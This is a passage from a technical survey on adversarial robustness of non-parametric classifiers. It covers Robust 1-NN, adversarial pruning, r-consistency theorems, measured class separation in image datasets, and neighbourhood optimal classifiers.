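They considered skipping the first two steps and keeping the largest separated subset, but rejected this because that subset can be unstable even for large samples. In their experiments they set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1. With these values and 2,000 training points, the method checks 157 neighbours of each point and requires at least 95 per cent of them to have the same label.

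The theorem for this algorithm covers inputs that lie well inside a region of confident labels and have enough data within a small distance τ. It states a robustness radius of at least s − 2τ, but the proof supports only half of that. A nearest-neighbour classifier changes its prediction midway between two differently labelled points, so if such points are slightly more than s apart, they are robust only up to about s/2. Robustness at radius r therefore requires a separation of 2r.

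Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks:

| Task | Features | Training points | Test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon (two interlocking crescents) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| MNIST, digit 1 or 7 | 784 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Abalone, older than 10.5 years or not | 7 | 500 | 100 |

The experiments compared Robust 1-NN with ordinary 1-NN and with two forms of adversarial training, which add perturbed copies of the training points under their original labels. On Halfmoon and Abalone, Robust 1-NN was more accurate than all three under both attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier, at every perturbation size. On MNIST, it was slightly worse for small perturbations and better for large ones. At a Euclidean distance of 3, the largest illustrated, a successful attack made a 1 ambiguous even to people, for instance by adding a faint horizontal stroke.

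They also tested a weaker attacker, which trains a substitute classifier by querying the target and then attacks the substitute. A kernel substitute agreed with Robust 1-NN on 90.9 per cent of Abalone test inputs, against 72.6 per cent for ordinary 1-NN, which suggests that removing training points leaves simpler decision regions. On MNIST, the substitute for Robust 1-NN was 95.4 per cent accurate and the one for ordinary 1-NN was 98.9 per cent accurate, so removing points probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

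### Why the Bayes classifier is the wrong target

Both theorems guarantee robustness only where the Bayes classifier is robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri pointed out in 2020 that it may not be robust anywhere, as on the 40 stripes of their oscillating example. The guarantee can also be insufficient in less extreme cases.

Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Between 0.3 and 0.7, 60 per cent of the labels are −1, and elsewhere all labels are +1. The Bayes classifier predicts −1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and +1 elsewhere, and is 84 per cent accurate. An adversary with r = 0.05 can change its prediction on any input within 0.05 of 0.3 or 0.7, which lowers its robust accuracy to 68 per cent. A classifier that always predicts +1 has an accuracy and a robust accuracy of 76 per cent, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy on this distribution.

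Nearest neighbours with a fast-growing k converge to the Bayes classifier and so to 68 per cent. Robust 1-NN with s = 0.1 and Δ below 0.1 reaches 72 per cent. It assigns the label −1 with high confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, so it must keep the −1 points there, even though removing them would make the classifier more robust.

### Two regions more than 2r apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, replaced the target. They looked for the classifier with the highest robust accuracy on the distribution, the adversarial Bayes classifier, and showed that finding it amounts to choosing two sets of inputs. Writing μ for the distribution of the inputs, the problem is to choose S₊ and S₋ so as to maximise

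∫ η(x) dμ(x) over S₊ + ∫ (1 − η(x)) dμ(x) over S₋,

subject to every point of S₊ being more than 2r from every point of S₋. (Yang and colleagues also allow a distance of exactly 2r, because they count a robustness radius of r as sufficient.) The first integral is the probability that an input falls in S₊ and carries the label +1, and the second is the same for S₋ and −1.

To prove this, let S₊ and S₋ be the inputs that a given classifier labels +1 and −1 with robustness radius r. These sets satisfy the distance constraint, since otherwise some point between them would need both labels. The objective equals the classifier's robust accuracy, so no classifier can exceed the maximum. Given the best pair of sets, a classifier that answers +1 within r of S₊ and −1 within r of S₋ attains the maximum, whatever it answers elsewhere. At r = 0, the constraint only prevents the sets from overlapping,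 and the solution is the ordinary Bayes classifier.

In the example with the noisy middle stretch, letting S₋ be the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and S₊ be everything outside 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72. Leaving S₋ empty and letting S₊ be the whole interval gives 0.76, which is higher because the gain from labelling the middle region −1 instead of +1 is smaller than the loss from the gaps on either side of it.

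### Adversarial pruning

A learner does not know η or μ, but it can use counts in place of probabilities. It then keeps as many training points as possible while ensuring that differently labelled ones are more than 2r apart. Yang and colleagues call this adversarial pruning, and any non-parametric method can then train on the remaining points. Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach as unstable. Yang and colleagues argued that the pruned sample should approximate the best pair of sets if the training sample is representative, and a proof for nearest neighbours and suitable kernels followed in 2020.

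For example, suppose six training points lie on a line. The points at 0, 1, 3 and 5 have label +1, and those at 2 and 6 have label −1. With r = 0.75, differently labelled points must be more than 1.5 apart, so the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 5 and 6 are too close. Without pruning, the nearest-neighbour classifier changes its prediction at 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, and only the training point at 0 is more than 0.75 from all three changes.

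At least two points must be removed, because the pairs (1, 2) and (5, 6) share no point and each must lose one. Removing 2 and 5 is enough, and it leaves +1 at 0, 1 and 3 and −1 at 6. The classifier then switches only at 4.5, and four of the six original points are robustly correct. Removing 2 and 6 also leaves four points, but they are all labelled +1, so the classifier predicts +1 everywhere. Two optimal subsets can therefore produce very different classifiers.

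For two classes, the general computation uses a graph whose vertices are the training points. An edge joins two differently labelled points if they are at most 2r apart. Pruning removes a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Because every edge joins a +1 point to a −1 point, König's theorem implies that this cover is the same size as a maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no endpoint. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds such a matching in time proportional to m√n for n points and m edges. If few pairs are close, so that m is proportional to n, the time grows roughly as n^1.5.

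*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) uses the same matching to bound the robust accuracy of any two-class model on a given sample. In the six-point example, no classifier can be robustly correct on more than four points. Before the computation was applied to adversarial robustness, *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) used it to improve the ordinary accuracy of nearest neighbours.

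### Why more classes are harder

With three or more classes, the number of disjoint close pairs no longer determines how many points must be removed. Three mutually close points of different classes contain only one disjoint pair, but two of them must be removed. Finding the smallest set of points to remove is then NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm probably does not exist. A greedy method removes both points of any close pair and repeats until no close pairs are left. Any solution must remove at least one point from each of these pairs, so the greedy method removes at most twice the minimum. On the six points it can remove 1, 2, 5 and 6, twice as many as necessary. The remaining points are still separated, but the classifier learns from less data.

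A second difficulty appears if the classifier may answer at random. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, consider three equally likely examples of different classes, where the adversary can move any two to a common point. A randomised classifier can be right half the time on each example if the adversary cannot move all three to the same point, but the best robust accuracy is one third if it can. For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the adversary can do this when the side is shorter than about 1.73r, but not when it is between about 1.73r and 2r.

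An exact computation must therefore record conflicts among larger groups of examples as well as pairs. With ten classes of 500 examples each, there are about 10²⁷ candidate groups. Dai and colleagues mostly avoid this search by considering only small groups, which gives a lower bound on the error. With two classes, a randomised classifier does no better than a deterministic one on a finite sample.

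### The region-based attack and the test of pruning

Yang and colleagues needed an attack that works without gradients to test defences, because nearest neighbours and decision trees divide space into convex regions with flat sides and give one label in each. For 1-NN, each region contains the points closest to one training example. The region-based attack finds the point nearest the input in every region with a different label, which is a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. It then returns the nearest of these points. No smaller perturbation changes the label, so the attack also certifies the robustness radius.

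The number of regions limits the method. A three-nearest-neighbour (3-NN) classifier with 2,000 training points can have up to 1.3 billion regions, and a forest of ten trees with 32 leaves each can have up to 10¹⁵. For 3-NN and random forests, Yang and colleagues therefore searched only 50 or 100 regions that contain nearby training points with a different label.

The exact attack needed an average change of 0.070 per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, against undefended 1-NN on the digits 1 and 7. The two earlier full-knowledge attacks that Wang and colleagues had used needed 0.161 and 0.262. Tests with those attacks can therefore make a classifier look much more robust than it is.

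Yang and colleagues scored each defence by the average distance to the closest adversarial example found, divided by the same average for the undefended classifier. They used nine two-class datasets, limited the largest change in any feature, and set the pruning parameter to 0.3. The table lists these scores, the share of training points that pruning kept, and the ordinary accuracy of 1-NN before and after pruning.

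| Dataset | Points kept | 1-NN accuracy | Robust 1-NN | Pruned 1-NN | Pruned 3-NN | Pruned tree | Pruned forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 80.5 → 82.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 2.37 | 1.04 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0 → 95.0% | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Forest cover | 71% | 72.5 → 68.5% | 4.38 | 4.38 | 3.31 | 4.51 | 2.13 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5 → 66.0% | 4.69 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
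| T-shirt or shirt | 61% | 80.0 → 76.5% | 1.93 | 2.59 | 1.75 | 2.57 | 1.77 |
| Dress or sandal | 87% | 100 → 98.0% | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.06 | 1.41 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100 → 75.0% | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.59 |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 92.0 → 84.0% | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 2.58 | 1.82 |
| Digit 1 or 7 | 86% | 97.5 → 96.5% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.26 |

Every pruned classifier scored above 1. Pruning matched Robust 1-NN on four datasets and beat it on the other five, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its better target. Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets. For trees and forests, they also tried robust splitting, which chooses each split by its worst case under attack. Pruning scored higher than robust splitting on six datasets for single trees and on seven for forests. The scores for 3-NN and forests are less certain because the approximate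 attack may miss closer adversarial examples.

The score has a weakness, since it averages only over inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier can raise it by mislabelling difficult inputs, and a constant classifier would have an unlimited score. On Fourclass, pruning tripled the distance for 1-NN but reduced its accuracy by a quarter. On Diabetes, pruning made 1-NN more robust, but its accuracy was 66.0 per cent, the same as that of a more heavily pruned 3-NN classifier that gave every input the same label.

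Vos and Verwer later used the matching bound to avoid such settings. For each dataset, they computed the bound at a range of radii and chose three at which it had fallen part of the way towards the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. On a dataset of blood donors, they found that a radius of 0.1 was already large enough that no classifier could beat the constant one.

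## Which non-parametric methods become robust with enough data (2020)

Yang and colleagues showed in experiments that pruning makes several methods more robust, but they did not prove that a pruned method reaches the best possible robust accuracy as the sample grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved this in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* for nearest neighbours and many kernel classifiers. They began with the easier case where the two classes lie more than 2r apart, and found that some consistent methods do not become robust even then.

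### The definition of r-consistency

Let A(f, r) be the robust accuracy of a classifier f at radius r, and A*(r) the highest robust accuracy that any classifier has at that radius. A learning method is r-consistent on a distribution if, for all positive ε, δ and γ with γ < r, there is a sample size N beyond which the learned classifier f satisfies

A(f, r − γ) ≥ A*(r) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. If this is true on every distribution, the method is simply called r-consistent. N may differ from one distribution to the next, so the definition does not demand any particular rate of convergence.

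The slack γ matters when the classes lie exactly 2r apart. Suppose the inputs of each class are spread evenly along one of two parallel line segments in the plane, directly opposite each other and 2r apart, and the adversary can move an input any distance less than r. A classifier that switches label at the midline is then robust on every input. The boundary of a single-nearest-neighbour classifier strays from the midline because the training inputs on the two segments do not line up exactly. Wherever the boundary is closer to one segment, the inputs there are vulnerable. At least one of any two directly opposite inputs is therefore vulnerable, so robust accuracy is at most ½ for every sample size. But the boundary gets closer to the midline as the sample grows, so robust accuracy tends to 1 at any fixed radius below r.

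### A histogram that stays fragile

On an r-separated distribution, A*(r) is 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that a histogram classifier can be consistent without reaching this value. Their histogram starts with one cube around all the data and splits any cube that contains more than k training examples into 2ᵈ equal cubes, where k grows with n but k/n shrinks to zero. A cube without examples gets the default label −1.

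Suppose positive inputs are uniform on 0 to 0.25 and negative inputs on 0.5 to 1, with the classes equally likely. The gap of 0.25 makes the data r-separated for r = 0.1. With enough data, the histogram creates a cell from 0.25 to 0.5, which contains no examples and so gets the label −1. An adversary can push any positive input between 0.15 and 0.25 into this cell. These inputs make up 40 per cent of the positive class and 20 per cent of all data, so robust accuracy is 0.8, even though the ordinary error tends to zero. More data does not help, because an empty cell never splits.

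If the default label is changed to +1, the histogram switches labels at 0.5. The vulnerable inputs are then the negative ones between 0.5 and 0.6, instead of inputs from the positive class, and robust accuracy is 0.9. A classifier that switches anywhere between 0.35 and 0.4 is robust on every input. The single-nearest-neighbour classifier switches in this range once the sample is large enough, because its boundary tends to 0.375.

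### Little weight on distant examples, wherever the adversary goes

The histogram fails in a place where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri turned this observation into a sufficient condition for weight-function classifiers. For an input X and a radius a, look at every point x′ within a of X, add up the weight that the method gives at x′ to training inputs more than b away from x′, and take the largest such total. In symbols, the condition is that for all 0 < a < b,

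E[ sup over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ a of Σ wᵢ(x′)·1{‖xᵢ − x′‖ > b} ] → 0 as n → ∞,

where the expectation is over both the sample and X. A method that meets this condition on an r-separated distribution is r-consistent there. The distance b has to exceed a because the adversary may have moved the input a distance of a away from all the data. The closest examples are then about a away, and the method must be free to use them.

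The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a small γ and cover all but a fraction ε of the probability with finitely many balls of radius γ, each with probability at least some α > 0.
2. Suppose that some point x′ within r − 3γ of one of these balls gives a third or more of its weight to training inputs farther than r away. Every input in the ball lies within r − γ of x′, so an adversary with that radius could move any of them there. For such a sample, the average over X in the condition (with a = r − γ and b = r) is at least α/3. Since the condition makes this average vanish, such samples become rare.
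3. The balls are too small to contain inputs of both classes. If a ball contains positive inputs, every negative input is more than r + γ away from any point within r − 3γ of the ball. The negative examples therefore have less than a third of the weight at such a point, and the classifier predicts +1.

The classifier is therefore robustly correct at radius r − 3γ on all but a fraction ε of the data, where both γ and ε can be arbitrarily small.

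The proof requires only that a finite number of small balls hold nearly all the probability, so the data distribution need not have a density. It can consist of point masses or lie on a curve. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri assume that finitely many balls of any given radius cover the input space, which is true of any bounded region in finite dimensions. The argument also works for unbounded distributions such as Gaussians, because a large enough ball holds almost all of their probability.

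Stone's theorem gives three conditions for ordinary consistency. Two of them, that no single example may dominate the vote and that the weights may not favour atypical inputs, are unnecessary on r-separated data, which has no label noise for the vote to average out. The third is that the weight of distant examples must vanish. Stone's theorem requires this only at inputs drawn from the distribution, which is enough for ordinary consistency on r-separated data, but for robustness it must hold at every point the adversary can reach.

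Histograms fit this framework imperfectly. A weight function's weights must by definition add up to 1, but in an empty cell every example has zero weight. Giving all examples equal weight there would satisfy the definition but violate the condition, because much of the weight would go to distant examples.

### Nearest neighbours and fast-decaying kernels

Nearest neighbours meet the condition whenever k/n tends to zero, so even k = 1 works. Each ball in the proof eventually contains at least nα/2 training inputs, which is more than k. A point within distance a of some input in the ball then has k training inputs within distance a + 2γ, so for small γ its k nearest neighbours all lie within distance b. Wang and colleagues required much larger values of k to outvote label noise, which r-separated data do not have.

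The same argument suggests why the theorem gives no useful sample size. The sample must include points from nearly all of the balls. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, 100 balls of radius 0.05 cover the unit square, but covering the ten-dimensional unit cube takes ten billion. If the data fill the cube, no realistic sample has points in most of these balls. Data confined to a small part of the cube need fewer balls.

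A classifier with a decreasing kernel K becomes robust with enough data if the bandwidth h tends to zero and, for every c > 1, K(cu)/K(u) tends to zero as u grows. The Gaussian kernel e^(−u²) satisfies the condition on K, as does any kernel that decays similarly fast. Suppose the adversary has moved a positive input to a point 0.3 from a positive example and 0.5 from the closest negative one. At h = 0.1, the negative example has e⁻¹⁶ times the weight of the positive one, or about one nine-millionth, and the ratio falls further as h shrinks. The result sets no limit on how fast h may shrink, unlike the standard theorems on kernel consistency.

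To show that some condition on the kernel is needed, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri place 10 per cent of the data at −1 with a negative label and 90 per cent at +1 with a positive label. They use the kernel e^(−min(u, 0.2)²), which stops decaying at u = 0.2. When the bandwidth h is small, both groups are past this cutoff at the point −0.7, so every training example has equal weight there and the positive majority wins. An adversary with r = 0.3 can move every input at −1 to −0.7, where it is misclassified, so robust accuracy is at most 0.9.

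This method is not consistent, although they present it as one that is consistent but not robust. At −1, each negative example has weight 1 and each positive one has weight e^(−0.04), or about 0.96. The positive examples are nine times as numerous, so they outweigh the negative ones by about 0.86 to 0.10, and the ordinary accuracy is also 0.9. Bhattacharjee's doctoral dissertation, *Theoretical Foundations of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), reprints the paper with the example unchanged.

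On the line, a classifier with the slowly decaying kernel 1/(1 + u²) is consistent for every distribution if the bandwidth h → 0 and nh → ∞. Consider the same two groups of data, with 10% of the examples at −1 labeled negative and 90% at 1 labeled positive. The classifier labels −1 correctly once h is small, because the positive examples are many bandwidths away. At a point between the groups, a distance t from −1, the ratio of negative to positive weight approaches 0.1/t² to 0.9/(2 − t)², so the negative group has more weight only if t < 0.5. The boundary therefore tends to −0.5, not the midpoint 0. For any r between 0.5 and 1, the data are r-separated, but the classifier's robust accuracy tends to 0.9 because a perturbation of size r can move the negative examples across the boundary.

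Kernels that drop to zero beyond some distance are also a problem, because they give no weight to any example at points between the classes. The method then falls back on a default label there, as a histogram does. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri exclude such kernels by requiring the kernel to be positive everywhere.

### Overlapping classes: prune first

When the classes overlap or lie too close together, A*(r) may be below 1. The method then applies adversarial pruning to the sample and trains a weight-function classifier on the m remaining examples x₁, …, xₘ. The theorem for this case has almost the same condition as before: for all 0 < a < b,

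E[ (1/m) Σᵢ sup over ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ a of Σⱼ wⱼ(x)·1{‖xⱼ − x‖ > b} ] → 0 as n → ∞.

The weights now come from the pruned sample, and an average over the remaining examples replaces the average over new inputs. If the condition holds, pruning followed by this classifier is r-consistent on the distribution.

The first part of the proof concerns the training sample. If the distant weight averages less than ε over the remaining examples, it exceeds one third on at most a fraction 3ε of them. On the others, the classifier is robustly correct at a radius slightly below r, because pruning has removed all nearby examples with the opposite label. Its robust accuracy on the full sample is therefore close to m/n or higher. No classifier can exceed m/n at radius r, because the examples on which it is robustly correct form a separated subset. This limit also applies to the adversarial Bayes classifier, whose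 robust accuracy on a large sample is close to A*(r), so m/n is at least about A*(r).

The second part extends this result to new inputs. A high training score is usually weak evidence that a flexible method will do well on new inputs, because the method may have memorised the labels. Robustness at the training points rules this out. A finite number s of balls of radius γ covers nearly all the probability. If a classifier is robustly correct at radius r on one training point in a ball, it gives the same answer at every point in that ball and is robust there at radius r − 2γ. We therefore only need to know which balls the classifier labels robustly, and with which labels. There are finitely many such combinations, so a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of all their probabilities at once.

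As printed, this step requires a sample proportional to s·2²ˢ, which is about 10⁶² for 100 balls. For a fixed accuracy and probability of failure, the standard bound for finitely many combinations requires only a sample proportional to s. But s can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Nearest neighbours with k/n → 0 satisfy the condition on every distribution. Pruning keeps at least half of the sample, because the examples of the more common class alone form a separated set. So k/m, where m is the number of examples left after pruning, also tends to zero. Kernel classifiers need the same two properties as on separated data.

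When η is 0.9 everywhere, pruning raises the limit of the single-nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy from zero to 90 per cent. In the earlier example with the noisy middle stretch, the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours after pruning tends to 76 per cent, the best possible, at radii just below 0.05. Neither nearest neighbours with a fast-growing k nor Robust 1-NN reaches that.

The theorem also applies when the largest separated subset is unstable, as it was for the six training points on a line. The proof uses only the size of the subset, so any largest subset gives nearly optimal robust accuracy on a large sample, even if the learned classifier does not converge as the sample grows. The proof is limited to two classes and does not cover greedy pruning.

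Like the theorem for separated data, this one assumes no density or smoothness and gives no rate. It also requires the user to fix one radius for all inputs in advance. Partly to avoid this, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed the extended Bayes classifier as an alternative target in 2021. It is more robust where the classes are farther apart, and methods can approach it without pruning. Kernel methods then need a kernel that decays fast and a bandwidth that shrinks slowly enough, and histograms can fail again. Because this target keeps the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes classifier, it coincides with that classifier on the 40 stripes of the oscillating example and is no more robust there.

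### The Half Moons experiment

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared 1-NN with histograms on the two crescents of the Halfmoon data as the training set grew. In the noiseless version, the classes were r-separated for r = 0.1. In the noisy version, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.08 made the classes overlap, and both methods trained on data pruned with r = 0.1. The adversary could change each coordinate by up to 0.1 in the noiseless version and 0.09 in the noisy one, which is 0.01 less than r. The attacks on both classifiers were exact, meaning they found an adversarial example whenever one existed.

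| Data | Method | Limit of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1-NN | 1 |
| No noise | Histogram | 0.5 |
| Noise, with pruning | 1-NN | 0.8 |
| Noise, with pruning | Histogram | 0.7 |

On the noiseless data, the histogram probably became less robust as the sample grew because its cells shrank. Nearly every positive input then had an empty cell within reach, and the histogram labels empty cells −1. The negative inputs, about half of the data, remained safe. This result is worse than the 0.8 on the two intervals because the crescents are thin, so no positive input lies deep inside its class. In the noisy version, the training inputs were more spread out, which may have left fewer empty cells near the positive ones.

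The results without noise match the theory closely. The noisy results are harder to judge because Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not report the best possible robust accuracy, A*(r), so 0.8 could be the optimum or fall short of it. Their proof provides a simple check, since the share of points that pruning keeps in a large sample estimates A*(r).

### Whether the training algorithms are to blame

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that, for non-parametric methods, it is "mostly the training algorithms that are responsible" for adversarial examples. They suggest that decades of work on accuracy may have sacrificed robustness. The two-interval example supports their conclusion. With unlimited data from the same distribution, a nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust but a histogram does not, so neither the distribution nor the sample size can explain the difference.

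The conclusion is too broad for real data. Overlap between the classes can limit the robustness of any algorithm, as it does on the 40 stripes. Zhang and colleagues later proved that, for data with a density and a smooth label probability, part of the robust error remains in the worst case even if the learner knows the distribution. This part can shrink more slowly than r when the label probability is rough.

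The theorems apply only when the sample size exceeds some unknown N, which may be larger than any available dataset. So if a classifier trained on real data is fragile, the theorems do not establish whether the cause is the algorithm or too small a sample.

Histograms fail here because they label empty cells arbitrarily, so their failures are weak evidence about algorithms in general. Giving each point in an empty cell the label of its nearest training input would fix the two-interval example. Neural networks, whose fragility prompted this research, are not weight-function classifiers, so the theorems do not apply to them.

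Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri considered it implausible that different classes lie very close together in real data, but they did not measure the distances.

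## How far apart the classes lie in real data, and how much that helps (2020–2022)

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (somewhat larger photographs in nine broad classes). If real data are r-separated, the closeness of the classes cannot explain why networks fail at radius r.

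For each training and test image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distances they found with the attack radii commonly used in experiments.

| Dataset | Usual r | 2r | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
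|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues had to set aside a handful of images for all the distances to exceed 2r. SVHN contains one photograph twice, labelled 1 and then 5, and Restricted ImageNet contains three that are each labelled both cat and dog. Such duplicates are rare in other collections too. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 4 among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 from the full ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10.

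### From separation to a robust classifier

For r-separated data, Yang and colleagues constructed a classifier that is perfectly accurate, robust at radius r and smooth near the data. For each class i, it computes fᵢ(x), the distance from x to the nearest point of that class divided by r, and it predicts the class with the smallest value. At an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is more than 2. Moving the input by at most r changes each value by at most 1, so f_y stays at or below 1, the others stay above 1, and the prediction does not change. Each fᵢ is also Lipschitz continuous, changing by at most 1/r per unit of distance. The classifier resembles 1-NN, but it measures the distance to the whole class, including inputs not in the sample.

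They concluded from this that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. Tsipras and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that the two conflict, based on an artificial distribution in which the classes overlap. Their proof requires perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means.

Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. Networks they trained with access to the test images reached at least 99.9 per cent robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without the test images, their best network reached 52 per cent on CIFAR-10.

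### A separated sample is weak evidence of a separated distribution

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only a sample of the distribution the theorem is about. They expect close pairs of images with different labels to be too rare to turn up in test sets. The CIFAR-10 figures support a limited version of this. None of the 10,000 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image with another label, so with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 in 10,000 new images would lie that close. But robustness depends on the distance to every image that the other classes could produce, not just to the 50,000 in the training set.

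In high dimensions these distances can be very different. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional unit cube, and the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. The classes touch, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 6.2 per cent at r = 0.031. Yet in a sample of 50,000, the closest two examples with different labels are typically about 0.92 apart, because two random points almost always differ greatly in at least one coordinate. By this measure, the sample looks far better separated than CIFAR-10.

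A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They assigned labels to the images at random, so that no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still above 2r on CIFAR-10 (0.125) and MNIST (0.231), though not on SVHN (0.012) or Restricted ImageNet (0). The true labels give larger minimum distances, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the classes are separated. But on CIFAR-10 the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changes, from 0.476 with random labels to 0.479 with the true ones. Most of the measured separation therefore comes from images being far from one another whatever their class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), which also found distances above the attack size, notes that an image far from other classes may be far from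 its own class as well.

The measurements also treat every label as certain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) cites a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images. Some of that disagreement may be due to carelessness, but if some images are truly ambiguous, no classifier can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy, however far apart the images lie.

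### One radius for uneven data

Even if the classes are separated, the gap between them may vary. On SVHN, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.094 apart, so a single radius that works for all training images must stay below 0.047. The average training image is 0.264 from the nearest one with another label, which would allow a radius of 0.13.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates the problem with four equally likely points in the plane. The two on the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), are 0.2 apart, and the two on the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), are 1.1 apart. The points in each pair have opposite labels. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for r = 0.1, although it passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right. A boundary that rises to 1.45 on that side would leave a margin of 0.55 around both right-hand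 points, but the two boundaries have the same robust error at r = 0.1. Raising r to 0.3 would make the rising boundary better on the right, but it would also force the two left-hand points to share a label, which lowers accuracy to 75 per cent.

### The neighbourhood optimal classifier

In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed the neighbourhood optimal classifier, which extends the Bayes classifier without using a fixed radius. Outside the support of the distribution (the places where data can occur), it uses the Bayes label of the nearest point in the support. On the four points, its boundary has a margin of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

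The region used to measure the classifier's robustness depends on the input x. It contains every point closer to x than to any part of the support where the Bayes label differs from that of x or η is exactly ½. It always includes a ball around x whose radius is half the distance to the nearest such part. The classifier's robust accuracy over these regions equals the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes classifier. No classifier with that accuracy can be robust over larger regions around every input, though one may be robust over larger regions around some inputs.

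A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if its robust accuracy approaches the Bayes accuracy over slightly smaller regions, in which points must be closer to x by some factor κ < 1. For weight-function classifiers, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that four conditions are sufficient:

1. The method is consistent in the ordinary sense.
2. For every p between 0 and 1, take the smallest ball around x that holds probability p. The total weight of training inputs outside this ball must vanish, uniformly over all points x in the space.
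3. The largest weight of any single example, multiplied by some growing sequence tₙ, must vanish.
4. log T/tₙ must vanish, where T counts the different groups of training points that the method can single out by weight and distance as x moves.

The second condition uses probability instead of a fixed distance because a point in a wide gap has no close training examples. The last two conditions ensure that the vote outweighs label noise everywhere at once. For nearest neighbours, T grows no faster than a power of n, so tₙ only has to grow faster than log n. The largest weight is 1/k, so k must also grow faster than log n.

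The requirement on the bandwidth h is severe for kernel classifiers. Besides the usual conditions and fast decay, (n/log n)·K(u/h) must grow without limit for every fixed distance u. With the Gaussian kernel, this means h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n). Going from a million examples to a trillion lowers 1/√(log n) only from 0.27 to 0.19.

In an experiment on circles of different sizes with 20 per cent label noise, an exponential kernel approached the best possible value of 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for larger κ. A polynomial kernel, which decays too slowly for the theorem to apply, was accurate but became less robust as κ grew. Each result is an average over three trials of only 20 test points.

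### Radii that depend on the distribution

Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at the same limit classifier, but used it to choose a radius. Their "margin rate" Φ(r) is the probability that an input lies within r of this classifier's boundary. If Φ(r) is at most ε, the Bayes classifier's robust error at r is within ε of the lowest possible, and so is the adversarial Bayes classifier's ordinary error. In the earlier example with the noisy middle stretch, Φ(0.05) is 0.2, and each error is 0.08 above its minimum.

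The right radius r can have a sharp upper limit. If the data consist of two equally likely inputs with opposite labels, the neighbourhood optimal classifier is perfectly robust for any r below half the distance between them. When r is just above half that distance, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50 per cent.

For real data, Chowdhury and Urner draw a ball around each training point, with a radius of c times the distance to the nearest training point with another label. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels do not overlap. They then add random points from each ball to the training set, with the same label as the original point. They prove that 1-NN trained on this larger set remains accurate on unperturbed inputs if labels are certain, but they do not prove that it is robust. In d dimensions, the required sample size contains the factor 3ᵈ·d^(d/2), which is about six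 billion when d is ten.

Label noise makes these radii misleading. When η is 0.9 everywhere, the constant classifier is robust at any radius, but the distance to the nearest opposite label shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri can allow noise because they rely on a vote among many neighbours and change neither the data nor the radius of each example.

In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), the published version of their work, Chowdhury and Urner argue that the data distribution should determine when a change of label is justified. This removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness largely by definition, since it demands little robustness where the classes are close, even though an adversary who can move every input by 0.05 can still do so there.

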